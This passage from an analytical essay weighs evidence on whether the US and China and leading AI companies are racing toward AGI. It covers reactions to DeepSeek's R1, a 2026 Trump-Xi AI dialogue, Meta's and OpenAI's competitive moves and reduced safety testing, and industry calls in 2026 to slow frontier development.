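Leopold Aschenbrenner has a better version of the argument, in which the leader gets far enough ahead to give up part of its lead to work on safety. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this, since a team with a large enough lead takes full precautions. Rendall and colleagues reply that a leader might not choose to do this, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be safe. They also doubt that China would wait while the United States finished building it.

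### How the two governments reacted to DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best reasoning model at a much lower price. On 27 January, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value because investors feared that companies would need fewer chips. If the US and Chinese governments were racing to build AGI, this was an obvious moment for both to speed up.

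President Trump called DeepSeek's R1 model a "wake-up call" for American industry. But he also welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI, and his next budget proposed cutting AI research. His administration's April ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China may have been partly a reaction to DeepSeek, but it lasted only until the summer. Stargate can't have been a response to R1, because its backers announced it the day after the model's release.

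American companies didn't cut their spending after DeepSeek released R1, though investors had feared they would. Within three weeks of the release, Meta announced capital expenditure of up to $65 billion for the year, Alphabet $75 billion and Amazon about $100 billion. Plans of that size take months to prepare, so DeepSeek probably had little to do with them. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, argued that cheaper AI would lead people to use far more of it, which is a commercial reason to keep building.

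After DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman promised to bring forward some of OpenAI's releases. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, but Altman had announced before R1 came out that o3-mini was about two weeks away. The clearer effect was that OpenAI gave free users access to a reasoning model for the first time.

In China, the strongest reactions came from DeepSeek's domestic rivals. Alibaba released a new model on the first day of the Lunar New Year holiday and claimed that it beat DeepSeek's. Baidu, which had long defended closed models, promised in February to make its next Ernie model open. Ten days later, Alibaba announced its 380 billion yuan spending plan. The public sector responded largely by installing DeepSeek's models.

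Companies in both countries reacted quickly to DeepSeek, mostly by changing their products and prices. Neither government is known to have responded by paying for a faster route to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that researchers were still moving between countries in 2025 and that many frontier models were open-weight, both of which would be strange if governments had thought they were racing for permanent dominance.

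### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, less than two weeks after several heads of American AI companies had called for a slowdown. He and President Trump both rejected those calls, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). They agreed to hold a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

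Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said there were "no specific new AI developments" from the Trump-Xi summit, as Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*. Trump intended to leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. The White House announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement on the agreement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it AI throughout.

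The agreement set no limit on training, chips or spending. By contrast, Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, China promised to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028. An exchange of views might change what each government believes about the other, but it doesn't let either check whether those beliefs are correct.

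China called dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The new dialogue had begun by 11 November, according to an announcement by the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump announced "joint guardrails" in Shenzhen later that month.

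The talks are weak evidence against a race, because governments that are racing also want to avoid accidents. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, set up a hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles. But Xi's and Trump's refusal to slow down isn't much evidence for a race to AGI either, since a government that wanted only economic growth would also refuse.

### Meta changes course

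The best evidence that rivals react to one another comes from companies. In April 2025, as DeepSeek and Alibaba were threatening Meta's position as the leading maker of open-weight models, Meta released Llama 4, which disappointed many developers. In June it agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's head, Alexandr Wang, to lead its new superintelligence laboratory. It reportedly offered some researchers at rival companies more than $100 million to join. Between January and July it raised its planned capital expenditure for the year from $60–65 billion to $66–72 billion.

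Meta comes close to passing all four tests. It stated a goal, put money into research well before that research had many paying customers, and acted soon after falling behind. It was also willing to lose a lot of money. In September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg told an interviewer that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was the greater risk if superintelligence arrived early. Meta's motive could still have been commercial, because it had once depended on Apple's and Google's phones to reach its users and didn't want to depend on another company's AI.

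Abraham and colleagues note that in 2025 Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company's AI team to work 60-hour weeks, which he described as necessary to win the AGI race. This doesn't show how many people worked longer hours as a result.

Release dates are weaker evidence. OpenAI presented GPT-4o in May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, but the timing probably reflects a wish for attention more than a change in its research. In response to Google's Gemini 3 in late 2025, Altman reportedly declared a "code red", told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, and postponed work on advertising and some other products. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within weeks. It sped up because of a rival and gave up some revenue to do so, but its immediate aim was to keep ChatGPT's users.

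### What companies gave up for speed

Competition also seems to have reduced the time for safety testing. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine its newest models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. A more efficient process could still leave less time to find unexpected problems. One tester said that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

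OpenAI had also promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite reports that the company broke this promise, and it disbanded the team in 2024. Computing power is the hardest resource for AI companies to get, so OpenAI had to choose between safety and other uses, though these included serving customers.

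OpenAI's April 2025 change to its safety policy is more revealing because the company gave rivals as the reason. It wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and remain more protective than the other developer. Even with those conditions, one company's carelessness could lower another's standards, as Armstrong and colleagues predicted.

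These cases show that companies react to one another and give up some safety for speed. Fierce competition for customers could also explain most of them. Meta's and Brin's cases are the hardest to explain that way, because both cited AGI or superintelligence as a reason for hurrying.

### The calls to slow down

In 2026 many of the people building frontier AI called for slower development. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the call.

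In November, Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require frontier companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators into their laboratories, and it would allow the government to block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

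Both proposals depend on others acting too. The employees wanted an international effort, and Amodei wanted a law that would bind his competitors as well as Anthropic. One would expect such proposals from people who think they are in a race and would prefer not to be. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, they need a binding rule, but in a coordination game a credible promise from the others could be enough.

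A company interested only in profit might also want such a law if it expected the rules to hurt its rivals more. David Sacks dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", which means using regulation to protect established companies. He may be partly right, because Anthropic could afford testing and evaluators more easily than a start-up could. But the waiting period would be hardest on companies that use their own models to build the next ones, and Anthropic's business plan depends on doing that. The employees are also harder to accuse of self-interest, since many own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable.

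Trump had already answered the September call by insisting that the United States would stay ahead of China, which left them little hope of help from the White House. No company has visibly changed its spending since then. Anthropic released its most capable public model in November, and the largest hyperscalers still look set to spend more in 2027. This doesn't prove that Amodei and the others were insincere, because companies had signed many of their contracts long before September, and a developer that slowed its research would still have to pay for its chips. A real slowdown would show up first in longer gaps between training runs or a smaller share of chips used for research, but companies don't publish either figure.

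Anthropic could adopt the 90-day waiting period without a law requiring it. By one measure, the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind, so the wait could use up nearly all of that lead if nobody else waited too.
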